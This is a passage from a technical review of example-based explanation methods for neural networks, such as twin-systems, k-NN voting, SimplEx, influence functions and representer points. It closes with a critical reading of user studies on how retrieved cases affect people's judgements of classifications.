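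When a single linear layer follows the activations, computing contributions takes one extra multiplication per activation, so there is little reason to leave the weights out. Activations alone are still a reasonable choice when the designer wants to compare cases without reference to any class.

Jeyakumar and colleagues found that the nearest cases were usually convincing for images, sounds and heartbeat traces, and that most of the people they surveyed preferred them for these kinds of data. For text, the nearest examples could seem unrelated to the query, and people preferred highlighted words. Jeyakumar and colleagues also warn that displaying training cases can expose personal data. This risk applies to every twin. For example, a bank could hardly show one customer another's loan application without removing much of the detail.

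### Taking the prediction from k-NN

*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) also searches on activations, but replaces the network's answer with a k-NN vote. Its method, EBE-DNN, trains a network, freezes it and uses the output of a chosen layer as each image's embedding. For a new image, EBE-DNN finds the k training images with the closest embeddings by cosine similarity and predicts their most common label.

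The explanation is a list of weights on the training images, which Dong and colleagues call an example attribution. Each of the k nearest neighbours has weight 1/k, every other image has weight zero, and the weights on a class add up to its share of the vote. If seven of ten neighbours are cats and three are dogs, each neighbour counts for 0.1 and "cat" wins by 0.7 to 0.3. These weights describe the vote exactly. With the embedding fixed, deleting an image outside the ten doesn't change the vote, and deleting one of the ten brings in the eleventh-nearest image, so anyone can work out the effect of a deletion. However, the ten neighbours don't fully explain the distances used to select them, because the network learned the embedding from all the training images.

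Dong and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, MNIST-Fashion and CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a widely used image network, taking embeddings from each of its 20 convolutional layers in turn.

- On MNIST, k-NN was more accurate than the network itself at every layer except the "top-most", whatever the value of k.
- On MNIST-Fashion, the same held for "layers 9 and below". The paper elsewhere uses "top" for the earliest layers, so this probably means layers 9 to 20.
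- On CIFAR-10, k-NN was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19, but much less accurate at layer 15.

The number of neighbours mattered much less than the layer. Dong and colleagues settled on ten for CIFAR-10, so ten images out of 50,000 account for each prediction. They treat the layer as a setting to tune. The accuracies come from the test images, so a designer who uses them to pick the best of twenty layers will overestimate that layer's accuracy on new images.

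The choice of layer also changes which images the user sees. For a photograph of a blue car, the first layers returned pictures with similar colours and textures, the middle layers returned cars with a similar hood and headlights, and the deepest layers returned vehicles that sometimes looked quite unlike the query. Six of the ten neighbours from layer 14 were blue, and Dong and colleagues infer from this that colour has a secondary role in the classification. The neighbours alone can't establish that, since blue cars may share other features.

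EBE-DNN explains the k-NN's prediction. The neighbours don't explain ResNet18 just because the k-NN is similarly accurate, since the two can still disagree on individual images. If ResNet18 predicts "dog" and the neighbours vote "cat", the designer has to choose which answer to use. If the designer uses the k-NN's answer, the question of fidelity that twins face doesn't arise. If the designer uses the network's answer, EBE-DNN becomes an unweighted twin and needs an agreement score.

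### Training a network to vote

NN-kNN builds the vote into the network. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version of a 2024 design. Each stored case has a label, a weight and a radius, and training can adjust all the numbers except the labels. A prediction takes five steps.

1. Sample some stored cases from each class.
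2. Pass the query and the cases through a feature extractor, such as the convolutional layers of an image network.
3. Compute the weighted distance between the query and each case.
4. Turn each distance into an activation, close to 1 for a case identical to the query and close to 0 for one that lies outside its own radius.
5. Multiply each activation by the case's weight, add up the results for each class, and predict the class with the largest total.

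The feature weights are partly global and partly local. The network learns a few sets of weights for the whole dataset, and it learns how to mix them for each case. With 128 features and four sets, each case needs four numbers of its own instead of 128.

One of the test datasets closely resembles the switch example, where global weights failed. It has two features, x and y. Only x matters when x is below 100, and only y matters otherwise. An ordinary network with four hidden layers was right 67% of the time, while NN-kNN reached 76% with one set of weights and 92% with four, including one that ignores x and another that ignores y. The two methods were closer on better-known small datasets. NN-kNN scored 0.986 on breast cancer against the ordinary network's 0.951, and 0.952 on Balance against 0.994.

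Ye and colleagues then used larger datasets: CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and film reviews sorted into five grades of sentiment (SST-5) or two (SST-2). The table gives accuracies with 500 sampled cases per query.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SST-5 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.689 | 0.875 | 0.376 | 0.776 |
| NN-kNN, trained together with its feature extractor | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.368 | 0.763 |
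| NN-kNN on the ordinary network's frozen features | 0.585 | 0.750 | 0.363 | 0.785 |
| Plain k-NN on the ordinary network's frozen features | 0.647 | 0.869 | 0.352 | 0.782 |

When the whole model trained together, it came within 1.3 points of the ordinary network on all four datasets. But these networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 classifier in Jeyakumar and colleagues' survey had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 87.8%, far ahead of either model here. We therefore can't tell from the table whether NN-kNN would match a strong network. Ye and colleagues also stopped training each model when its test accuracy levelled off, which probably makes every score a little too high.

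The frozen rows matter most to someone who already has a network. On images, NN-kNN lost more than ten points when it used existing features, and plain k-NN did better. Ye and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to features not trained for comparing cases. NN-kNN therefore suits a designer who can train a new model, and its cases explain only that model.

Within those limits, the cases are connected exactly to the prediction, because their activations add up to the class totals. For the review "I loved looking at this movie", the most active case was "I loved this film", with an activation of 0.47, and the next, at 0.17, was a negative review. However, showing only the top few cases leaves out the rest of the sum, and the features are as hard to interpret as those of any latent layer. Ye and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on users.

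### One case-based reasoner for each class

In *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, Bayrak and Bach (2023) keep the network as the predictor and add an agent for each class. Each agent is a small case-based reasoner that holds only the cases of its class. The designer computes SHAP values for each class and uses them as the agent's feature weights, so income might count heavily among approved loans and missed payments among rejected ones. An expert can adjust the weights or remove invalid cases.

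For a new query, each agent returns its most similar case with a similarity score, and the system shows the user the case with the highest score. It presents the case as supportive if its class matches the network's prediction and as contrastive otherwise. It also shows the similarity score as a confidence score and lists features in order of importance and difference. Comparing the agents' scores is fair only if they share a scale, which is harder to ensure when each agent weights the features differently.

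A COLE-HP twin would show a case from the predicted class every time. Here, a mismatch serves as a warning that the nearest past experience points the other way. Bayrak and Bach evaluate the system by its support, the share of predictions that receive a supportive case, and by a measure they call rigidity:

rigidity = |1 − support / accuracy|

Accuracy here means the network's accuracy. Lower rigidity is better, on the reasoning that a good explainer should support the network about as often as the network is right.

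| Task | Test cases | Network accuracy | Support | Rigidity as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression level of students | 21 | 0.24 | 0.476 | 0.984 |
| Use of a back-pain app | 69 | 0.58 | 0.696 | 0.199 |
| Wine quality | 1,950 | 0.77 | 0.990 | 0.220 |

The last rigidity doesn't follow from the formula, which gives about 0.29. The reported figure equals support minus accuracy.

Support is in effect an agreement score, so the wine twin would score very well on Kenny and Keane's test and poorly on this one. Neither number shows whether the system contradicts the network when the network is wrong. A system that supported a random 77% of the wine predictions would have a rigidity of zero. In the wine test, the network made about 450 mistakes and the system contradicted it only 20 times, so more than 430 wrong predictions came with a supportive case. The paper doesn't report the share of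 contrastive cases that fall on wrong predictions, which would be a better measure.

Because each agent returns its own best case, a designer could also always show the user two cases to compare, the nearest from the predicted class and the nearest from any other class. Bayrak and Bach don't pursue this use.

### Rebuilding a prediction from chosen cases

The methods so far return whole neighbours. SimplEx, introduced by Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021) in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, instead approximates the query with a mixture of cases. The user chooses a set of examples, called the corpus, which need not come from the training data. SimplEx then finds nonnegative weights, summing to 1, that bring the weighted average of the corpus's latent vectors as close as possible to the query's. If the network's last layer is linear, the same weighted average of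 the corpus examples' scores approximates the network's scores for the query.

If the corpus in the worked example is (0, 4) and (2, 2), half of each gives the query, (1, 3). The corpus cases score 0.4 and 8.2 for class A, which average to the query's 4.3, and 4 and 2 for class B, which average to its 3. The two cases belong to different classes and neither is especially near the query, so a good mixture can contain cases that would be odd explanations alone.

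The residual is the distance between the mixture and the query. For a query at (5, 5), the closest mixture this corpus allows is (2, 2). The residual is then about 4.2, a sign that the corpus can't account for the query. Crabbé and colleagues used the residual to pick out British prostate-cancer patients from a mixed group, with a model and a corpus built on American patients, and it worked more reliably than nearest neighbours. On American patients and on MNIST, mixtures of about five cases reproduced the network's outputs almost perfectly, and more closely than averages of neighbours did.

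The choice of corpus can change the user's conclusion. In one example, the model misclassified a British patient. An American doctor's corpus contained similar patients whom the model had classified correctly, but the model had misclassified the most relevant patient in a British doctor's corpus.

### Asking what the training data did

A retrieved case answers the question "what is this like?" Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from robust statistics, instead estimate the effect of removing a training case. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to language models, with a score that amounts to

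influence(z, q) = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the network's error on training case z, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Together they give an estimate of how much the case moved the network's weights. ∇L(q) converts that movement into a change in the error on the query, measured against the class the network predicted. A positive score means that removing z should lower the network's confidence in its prediction.

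The theory behind influence functions assumes a smooth, convex training problem, which deep networks don't have, though Koh and Liang report that the estimates remain useful. Removing one training case from millions also usually changes very little. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the most influential cases are likely to look like the query, but in tests by Hanawa and colleagues, influence functions usually returned a case from a different class from the predicted one.

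Representer points divide up the score itself. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that if training penalises large weights in the last layer and has fully settled, the score for a class is a sum over the training cases:

score(q) = Σᵢ αᵢ · (fᵢ · f_q)

Here fᵢ and f_q are latent vectors, and αᵢ is proportional to how strongly case i was still pushing on the score when training ended. A training case that the network fits perfectly has αᵢ = 0, so it contributes nothing even if it is the query's nearest neighbour. Negative terms are informative too. When a network mislabelled an antelope as a deer, the cases that weighed most against "antelope" included pictures that contained antelopes but were labelled as other animals.

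For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to imitate the network's outputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this took under a minute and reproduced the outputs almost exactly. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer points are more numerically stable than influence functions but use only the final layer's representation, while influence functions use the whole model.

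Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, fit a linear model to the latent vectors and split its scores into a related sum of contributions from supporting and opposing cases. If each fitted score is within ε of the network's and the highest fitted score leads by more than 2ε, the linear model and the network must choose the same option. With an error of at most 0.1, a lead of 0.25 guarantees agreement, but a lead of 0.15 does not.

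### Matching the method to the need

| Method | Model that predicts | What it compares | What ties the cases to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE twin | Network | Contributions to the predicted class | A limit on the gap in score |
| ExMatchina | Network | Activations | Similar activations only |
| Bayrak and Bach's twin | Network | Features with SHAP weights for each class | A check that the classes match |
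| EBE-DNN | k-NN | Activations at a chosen layer | The neighbours' vote, exactly |
| NN-kNN | The NN-kNN model | Extracted features with learned weights | The activated cases' total, exactly |
| SimplEx | Network | Mixtures of latent vectors | The same mixture of scores, up to the residual |
| Representer points | Network, with its last layer refitted if necessary | Latent vectors, scaled by training error | An exact sum over all training cases |
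| Influence functions | Network | Effects on the trained weights | An estimate of the effect of removal |

A twin is the natural choice when a network is already in use and its predictions must not change. The designer should search on contributions if the network's weights are available, and should restrict the search to the predicted class if a case from another class would only confuse the user.

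If the designer can change the predictor, EBE-DNN is worth trying before a twin because it needs no new training. If k-NN on one of the network's layers matches the network's accuracy on validation data, the designer can deploy it and show a rejected borrower the actual cases that decided the vote. NN-kNN needs a full training run and has not yet been shown to compete with strong networks, but it looks promising for small tabular datasets in which different features matter in different regions.

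SimplEx suits organisations that can't show their training data, or users who prefer familiar cases. Its residual also makes it the best of these methods for spotting queries unlike anything in the corpus. Bayrak and Bach's agents might serve as a second opinion, though they almost never disagreed with the network on the wine data.

Influence functions and representer points are more useful to developers who want to repair a model, because they can identify the training cases that pushed a prediction the wrong way. In a test by Yeh and colleagues with 40% of the labels flipped, checking cases in order of their representer values uncovered as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and correcting them gave a more accurate model. Neighbours can help with this too. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) used k-NN on a language model's internal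 representations to find mislabelled examples and spurious associations the model had learned.

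## Highlighting the parts of a retrieved image that mattered

When a twin retrieves a past house sale, the designer can list the named features that made it similar. When it retrieves a photograph, the search compares activations, which have no names. Suppose a network labels an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and the twin explains this with a training image of an electric guitar. The user can't tell whether the twin matched the two pictures on the body, the strings or the lighting. In a convolutional network, though, the designer can trace the activations back to places in the image and mark those places.

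### Feature activation maps

The tracing builds on class activation maps, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They work in networks that average each map of the last convolutional output into one activation and then apply a single linear layer. A class score in such a network is a weighted sum of averages, so it is also an average of weighted sums:

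score(c) = b(c) + average over all positions (i, j) of Σₖ Wₖc · Cᵢⱼₖ

Here Cᵢⱼₖ is the value of map k at row i and column j, Wₖc is the weight from activation k to class c, and b(c) is the bias. The sum over k gives one number per position, and these numbers form the class activation map. Software enlarges this map to the size of the image and overlays it as a heatmap.

In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane adapted the idea to show a single feature. Their feature activation map is for the latent feature that contributed most to the prediction. It multiplies each value in the convolutional output by the weight connecting it to that feature, then adds up the products at each position. In a network where each latent feature is the average of one convolutional map, the feature activation map is the map that was averaged.

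A feature activation map and a class activation map can highlight different parts of an image. Suppose a prediction depends on three latent features, each with a weight of 1 to the predicted class, and each feature's map has four positions. The first feature's map has an 8 in the top left and zeros elsewhere, so the feature contributes the average, 2. The other two maps each have a 6 in the top right and zeros elsewhere, so their features contribute 1.5 each. The feature activation map highlights the top left because the first feature contributes most. The class activation map sums all three maps, giving 8 in the top left and 12 in the top right, so it peaks in the top right.

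Kenny and Keane drew feature activation maps for a handwritten 4 and its three nearest neighbours. The maps marked the gap across the top of the digit, which is closed in a 9, and the nearest case from another class was a 9. Examples like this are the only evidence the 2019 paper gives for the maps. Kenny and colleagues later pointed out that the maps can't pick out several separate features, that they depend on particular architectures, and that nobody had compared them with other methods.

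### Matching regions in the latent layer

In 2023 Kenny and colleagues published two algorithms that can mark several regions of a query and link each one to a region of a training image. The algorithms were inspired by networks that learn prototypes of image parts during training, but they work on an already trained network. The first, the latent method, has five steps.

1. Run the query through the network and keep the last convolutional output, a grid with d numbers at each position.
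2. Compute an activation map and find the position with the highest value. The d numbers there represent the region to explain.
3. Retrieve the query's 50 nearest neighbours from the training data.
4. Compute the grid and the activation map for each neighbour, and keep only the positions whose value exceeds that neighbour's highest value divided by α.
5. Among all the positions kept, find the one whose d numbers are closest to those of the query's region, and draw a box around both regions.

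Without the threshold in step 4, the closest match might be a patch of grass that played no part in the neighbour's classification. If α is 5 and a neighbour's highest value is 10, only positions above 2 qualify.

To mark more regions, the designer repeats the search with the next-highest positions. When a network misclassified a leopard as a cheetah, Kenny and colleagues marked three regions and showed three close matches for each, which may help the user work out what a region represents. In the guitar example, the box fell on the fretboard, and they concluded that the network had learned to associate fretboards with electric guitars.

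A box gives only a rough location. ResNet50, one of the networks Kenny and colleagues tested, normally ends in a 7 × 7 grid, but a unit that deep in the network responds to pixels well outside its own square. The user sees the image with the best-matching region, which could be the fiftieth-nearest neighbour overall. Kenny and colleagues expect a larger pool of neighbours to give better matches, but stopped at 50 because of the computing time. A distant neighbour's score can be quite different from the query's, so showing one loses some of the benefit of searching by contributions.

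### Matching image segments

The second algorithm, unlike the first, needs no convolutional layers. It divides images into superpixels, which are segments of adjacent, similar pixels.

LIME, which here alters the image by hiding segments, first finds the query's most important segment. The algorithm then hides the rest of the image, enlarges the segment to the network's input size while keeping its proportions, and records the network's latent vector for it. It does the same for every segment of every neighbour and looks for the vector closest to the query segment's.

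Here too, only important segments qualify. The algorithm measures a segment's importance by hiding the rest of the neighbour's image and recording the network's score for the class it originally predicted. This score must exceed the neighbour's highest segment score divided by a constant, β. Kenny and colleagues developed this measure because LIME was too slow to run on the neighbours as well.

The method still takes a lot of computation. With 30 segments in each of 50 neighbours and two runs of the network per segment, one query needs about 3,000 runs, compared with 51 for the latent method.

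In one example from Kenny and colleagues, a network mistook a zebra for a fence, and the algorithm matched the blue background and the grass to training images of fences. They interpreted this as a bias that the network had learned. The match is a good reason to suspect a bias, but a developer would still want to change the background and see whether the prediction changes.

### Hiding and keeping regions of the query

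The first experiment compared ways of finding the regions of a query image that the network relies on: class activation maps, feature activation maps, the superpixel measure, LIME and random regions. It used ResNet34 on 500 validation images from CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and ResNet50 on 500 from ImageNet.

One test kept only the marked region of the image, and the best method was the one that left the highest score for the originally predicted class. The other test hid only that region, and the best method was the one that lowered that score most. To make the comparison fair, Kenny and colleagues first isolated a superpixel, then took an area of the same size from the highest values of each map.

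Superpixels did best in the keeping test, especially with more than 30 segments per image. This is weak evidence for them, because the superpixel measure picks the segment with the highest score when everything else is hidden, and the test measures the same thing. Kenny and colleagues added the hiding test because of this worry, although they think their results show no such bias. LIME performed about as well as the superpixel measure. Class activation maps were the most consistent across the tests. Feature activation maps did somewhat worse, probably because each shows only one of ResNet50's 2,048 latent features.

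All the methods did poorly when they hid regions of ImageNet photographs. Kenny and colleagues suggest that these photographs often contain several objects that help the network classify them, so removing a small area has little effect. The superpixel methods did worse than hiding random regions on ImageNet, despite the paper's general statement that every method beat random. Kenny and colleagues think this is because a hidden superpixel preserves the object's outline, while the other methods hide smoother areas that distort it. They didn't test this explanation directly.

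Both tests also give the network pictures unlike any it was trained on, so a change in score may partly reflect how unusual the picture is. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) identifies this kind of mismatch between training and test images as one of two problems with established tests on real images.

### Fine-tuning on altered training images

The second experiment was the retraining test mentioned earlier. For each value of α and β, Kenny and colleagues hid the qualifying regions of the training images, continued training for 2,500 iterations, and measured test accuracy every 50 iterations. They compared the fall in accuracy with the fall after hiding random regions. As a check, they also hid the training images completely, and the network could then only guess.

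Class activation maps did significantly better than feature activation maps and random regions for α between 3 and 20. The gap between superpixels and random regions was largest with β set to infinity, which includes every segment with a positive score. On the bird images, accuracy was 45.86% with superpixels hidden and 61.55% with random regions hidden. On ImageNet, the two accuracies were much closer, at 65.68% and 68.41%. When all the methods hid equal areas, class activation maps did best, and feature activation maps and superpixels were about equal. Kenny and colleagues did not try other architectures because collecting the data took about two months on two Nvidia V100 processors.

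The thresholds are loose and exclude only the least relevant parts of a picture. With β at infinity, the superpixel method hid about 66% of each ImageNet picture on average, and class activation maps with α at 5 hid roughly as much, so about two-thirds of a neighbour's picture can qualify as a match. The experiment also hid all the qualifying regions at once, so it can't show that the one region in the user's box mattered.

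Kenny and colleagues advise some caution because the results come from retrained networks, but they note that researchers have accepted similar tests. Their precedent is *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. A tester deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the network, and counts a larger fall in accuracy as evidence of a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues observed that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

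Other work has found problems that bear more directly on the 2023 results. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a retrained network can infer the class from the location of the hidden pixels alone, for example from a hole shaped like a heron. Kenny and colleagues appear to have tested on whole images, where a network that had come to rely on holes would do badly. This would make a method that traces outlines look better than it is.

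Smooth maps may also have an advantage in ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing its method's maps was enough to bring their ROAR results up to those of the best methods, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Class activation maps are blurry because they start as a coarse grid. Their blurriness could explain part of their lead over superpixels, but it is a poorer explanation of their lead over feature activation maps, which come from the same grid.

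The recommended settings were:

| | Latent method | Superpixel method |
|---|---|---|
| Network required | Convolutional | Any with a latent vector and a final linear layer |
| Finding the query's region | Class activation map | LIME |
| Qualifying regions in neighbours | Above a fifth of the highest value (α = 5) | All with a positive score (β = ∞) |
| Segments per image | – | 30 |
| Approximate time on an ordinary processor | 2 seconds | 60 seconds |

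The times are labelled "n=10". Elsewhere in the paper n is the number of neighbours searched, so searching all 50 would probably take longer. The latent method is the obvious choice for a convolutional network, and Kenny and colleagues used it in their user study, with a single box per image.

### Which features decided the retrieval

A highlighted region shows what influenced the network, but not why the retriever ranked one case above another. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond single-model XAI* that k-NN, though considered interpretable, still lacks a proper measure of which features decided a prediction. They propose a measure in which a feature's importance is the query's average gap on that feature from its nearest cases in the other class, minus its average gap from its nearest cases in the predicted class.

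Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, go further and rewrite k-NN as a neural network that always gives the same answer. They assume two classes and an odd k. With k = 5, a class wins if its third-nearest case is closer to the query than the other class's third-nearest case, because it then has at least three of the five votes. In general the deciding cases are number q = (k + 1)/2 in each class. For a query x, a positive case u and a negative case v, the difference in squared distance is

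‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖² = (x − m) · w, with m = (u + v)/2 and w = 2(u − v)

The squared terms in x cancel, leaving a linear function of the query. The first layer of the equivalent network has one such linear unit for each pair of one positive and one negative case. The second layer takes the q-th largest value over the positive cases, and the third takes the q-th smallest over the negative ones. The network's output is positive exactly when the vote is positive.

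Layer-wise relevance propagation can then pass the output back to the features. This was impossible with the original vote, which jumps from one class to the other and so has no useful slope. Bley and colleagues spread the output over several neighbours around the q-th in each class. The whole explanation takes about as much computation as two k-NN predictions.

They tested it on eleven two-class datasets by deleting features in order of importance and recording when the vote flipped. Their method beat both SHAP and simple deletion of single features on nine of the eleven. On the PneumoniaMNIST images, it scored 0.189 against 0.850 for SHAP, on a scale from −1 to 1 where lower is better. Deleting one feature rarely changes a vote, so the two rival methods get little information from each deletion. Some of the other wins were small, such as 0.623 against 0.632 on a raisin dataset.

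None of this work involved a twin, but the same arithmetic applies because COLE runs ordinary k-NN on contribution vectors. With k = 1, the simplest version takes the difference between the query's squared distances to two cases and splits it by feature. In the earlier example with two classes, the query's contributions were (4, 0.3), those of the retrieved case t2 were (4.4, 0.15), and those of t1, from the other class, were (0, 3). The first activation accounts for (4 − 0)² − (4 − 4.4)² = 15.84 of the difference, and the second for (0.3 − 3)² − (0.3 − 0.15)² = 7.27. About 69% of t2's advantage over t1 therefore comes from the first activation.

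A lender could use this to tell a rejected applicant that the twin retrieved this past rejection rather than the nearest approval mainly because of missed payments. For images, the designer could take the activation with the largest share and draw its feature activation map on both pictures to highlight what contributed most to the retrieval.

The method works best for a network with a single sigmoid output, because contributions in a softmax twin can refer to the scores of different classes. If the search covers only the predicted class, there is no vote to explain. The explanations may also be unstable. Vascotto and colleagues compared their k-NN measure with explanations of a random forest and a neural network. On average, the k-NN measure was the least consistent between a query and slightly altered copies of it, so two nearly identical applicants could get different reasons.

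## Testing the explanations on people

The agreement score and the tests with hidden regions compare one calculation with another, so they can't show whether a retrieved case helps the person who sees it. Keane and Kenny's 2019 survey found fewer than five papers with adequate user tests of whether cases make a model easier to interpret, and Dodge criticizes the method for this gap. The Dublin researchers have since run most of the user studies of twin-systems, asking people to judge how a network had classified images.

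### Rating a network's reading of digits

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments and summarises an earlier one with the same design. Participants saw handwritten digits from MNIST, each with the class that a convolutional network had given it. Some of these classifications were real mistakes by the network, and the researchers chose how many to show. With each digit, some participants saw three neighbours that a twin had retrieved for it, and others saw three unrelated images. Everyone rated how far they agreed that the classification was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

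The earliest study used 30 digits, 6 of which (20%) the network had misclassified. The next had 165 participants and error rates of 3%, 30% or 60%. People who saw neighbours gave the wrong classifications an average rating of 1.82, against 1.62 from people who saw unrelated images. The last study had 184 participants and error rates from 4% to 28%, and the corresponding averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Neighbours made no difference to the ratings of correct classifications.

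These effects are small. A gap of 0.2 is equivalent to one person in five giving a rating one point higher, and both groups still clearly rejected the errors. The result for correct classifications is not very informative, because people in a later study with the same task rated them 4.8 out of 5 on average, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The design also can't show whether the neighbours made the errors look better or the unrelated images made them look worse.

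Showing people neighbours did not raise their trust in the network either. Trust fell as the share of errors rose above 4%, and people also judged the network less correct and less reasonable. This seems a sensible response to what they saw, but the researchers had chosen which digits to show. The network in the later study was about 96% accurate, so a 30% error rate among the digits shown reflects how they were selected more than how well the network performs.

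The 2021 journal article by Kenny, Ford and colleagues, which named COLE-HP, probably reports these same three studies. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, describe it as reporting a series of user studies on MNIST with the same task and findings. Errors seemed more correct to people when shown with neighbours, correct classifications did not, and trust fell as errors accumulated. The article and the 2020 paper should therefore count as one body of evidence.

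### Boxes on photographs

In their 2023 study, Kenny and colleagues tested whether highlighting the matched region of an image with a box adds anything to showing the neighbour alone. They asked 163 people to rate 32 classifications of ImageNet photographs, each shown with one nearest neighbour, on the same five-point scale. The network had misclassified 24 of the photographs, and the other 8 served as attention checks. They split the 24 errors at random into two sets of twelve, A and B. One group saw set A without boxes and set B with them, and the other group saw the reverse.

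The first reported result is that errors with boxes averaged 1.93 in set B and 1.77 in set A, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). This compares different photographs, all with boxes, rated by different people, so it can't show what effect the boxes had.

A footnote in the paper gives a more likely reason for the gap, which is that people rated set B higher in general. If they rated it 0.2 higher with or without boxes, then boxes would seem to raise ratings by 0.2 in the group that saw them on set B and lower ratings by 0.2 in the group that saw them on set A. Kenny and colleagues found this kind of reversal between the two groups, which suggests that boxes had little effect overall.

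Kenny and colleagues then looked for ambiguous photographs, meaning errors that people had still rated above 2 on average. There were three in set A and four in set B. The four in set B averaged 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. This compares ratings of the same photographs with and without boxes, but the evidence is weak. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The researchers also chose the photographs after seeing the ratings, and they report the effect only for set B.

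### Judging digits in a script one can't read

Ford and Keane studied what happens when people can't check the network's answer for themselves. In their 2022 study, 96 English speakers from the US, the UK and Ireland judged classifications of ordinary digits and of digits in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. Each person rated 21 classifications from each dataset, 12 correct and 9 wrong, each shown with three neighbours. Before rating each dataset, they saw a labelled average image of every digit in it. The researchers matched the two sets of images for how far they departed from those averages.

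| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct classifications | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong classifications | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Correct classifications recognised as correct | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Seconds spent on a correct classification | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds spent on a wrong classification | 15.4 | 15.4 |
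| Helpfulness of neighbours, correct classifications | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of neighbours, wrong classifications | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The 43% for Kannada errors may be worse than it looks. Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as "identified as correct" and 1 or 2 as "identified as an error". With 96 people each rating 12 correct classifications, there should be 1,152 judgements of correct items per dataset, but the paper's totals are 1,144 and 1,097, so they seem to leave out ratings of 3. If the percentages for errors also leave them out, then 57% of the remaining judgements rated wrong Kannada classifications as correct.

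The neighbours may have contributed to this. When the network makes an error, the twin mostly retrieves images from the wrong class, and three similar shapes that all carry the network's label look like confirmation to someone who can't read Kannada. Participants' trust in the system did not differ between the two scripts, even though they were much worse at telling when it was wrong in one of them.

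Every participant saw the neighbours, so this study cannot show whether they helped or harmed people's judgements. Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours helped people judge correct classifications in the unfamiliar script but did not help with errors. Testing either claim would require a group that judged the Kannada digits without neighbours.

### Showing typical cases instead of near ones

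In 2025 Ford and Keane tried to help non-experts by changing which cases they see. Their method, feature-guided neighbour selection (FGNS), selects training images typical of the predicted class, whereas COLE-HP selects images close to the query. If the network has misclassified the query, typical members of the wrong class should make the mismatch easy to see.

FGNS first runs LIME on 1,000 training images from each class and keeps the image segments that often turn out to be important. It checks them with SAGE, a method that estimates a feature's importance across a whole dataset, and reduces them to seven masks, each marking a region of the image. It then builds a prototype of the class, in which every pixel is the median of that pixel over the class's training images. Finally, it scores each candidate image N in the predicted class c by

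L = ρ · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P_c)‖²

where Mᵢ is mask i, P_c is the prototype and ρ is a constant that Ford and Keane set to 1. The user sees the three images with the lowest scores, which are the ones closest to the prototype in the regions that matter.

This formula does not include the query, so if FGNS scores every training image in the class, all queries with the same predicted class get the same three images. The images can differ only if the software first narrows the candidates to the query's neighbours. Ford and Keane describe the method both ways. In the first version, the images show what a typical member of the class looks like, but not why the network put this particular query in that class.

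The user study had 98 participants, who were not selected for knowing Kannada. Each rated 36 classifications of Kannada digits, half of which were wrong. One group saw three neighbours from COLE-HP and the other saw three images from FGNS.

| | COLE-HP | FGNS |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong classifications | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of correct classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of classifications judged rightly | 0.65 | 0.70 |
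| Share judged wrongly | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Seconds per classification | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The FGNS group judged about two more of the 36 classifications correctly per person, and it was faster. It was also better at rejecting errors, without being more suspicious of correct answers. The groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the images or how much they trusted the system. Ford and Keane think this may be good, since people judged better without placing more trust in a system they didn't fully understand.

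This is the best evidence so far that the choice of cases affects how well people catch a network's errors. But it is awkward for twin-systems, because the FGNS images, which helped more, were less like the query. Their average distance was 6.87 from the query and 4.14 from the prototype, compared with 4.92 and 5.55 for COLE-HP. A faithful twin retrieves cases that the network treats like the query, and for a misclassified query those cases make the error look reasonable. Showing why the network erred and helping users notice the error may therefore require different images. A chart of labelled Kannada digits beside each query might help users notice errors as well as FGNS does, but the study had no group that saw one.

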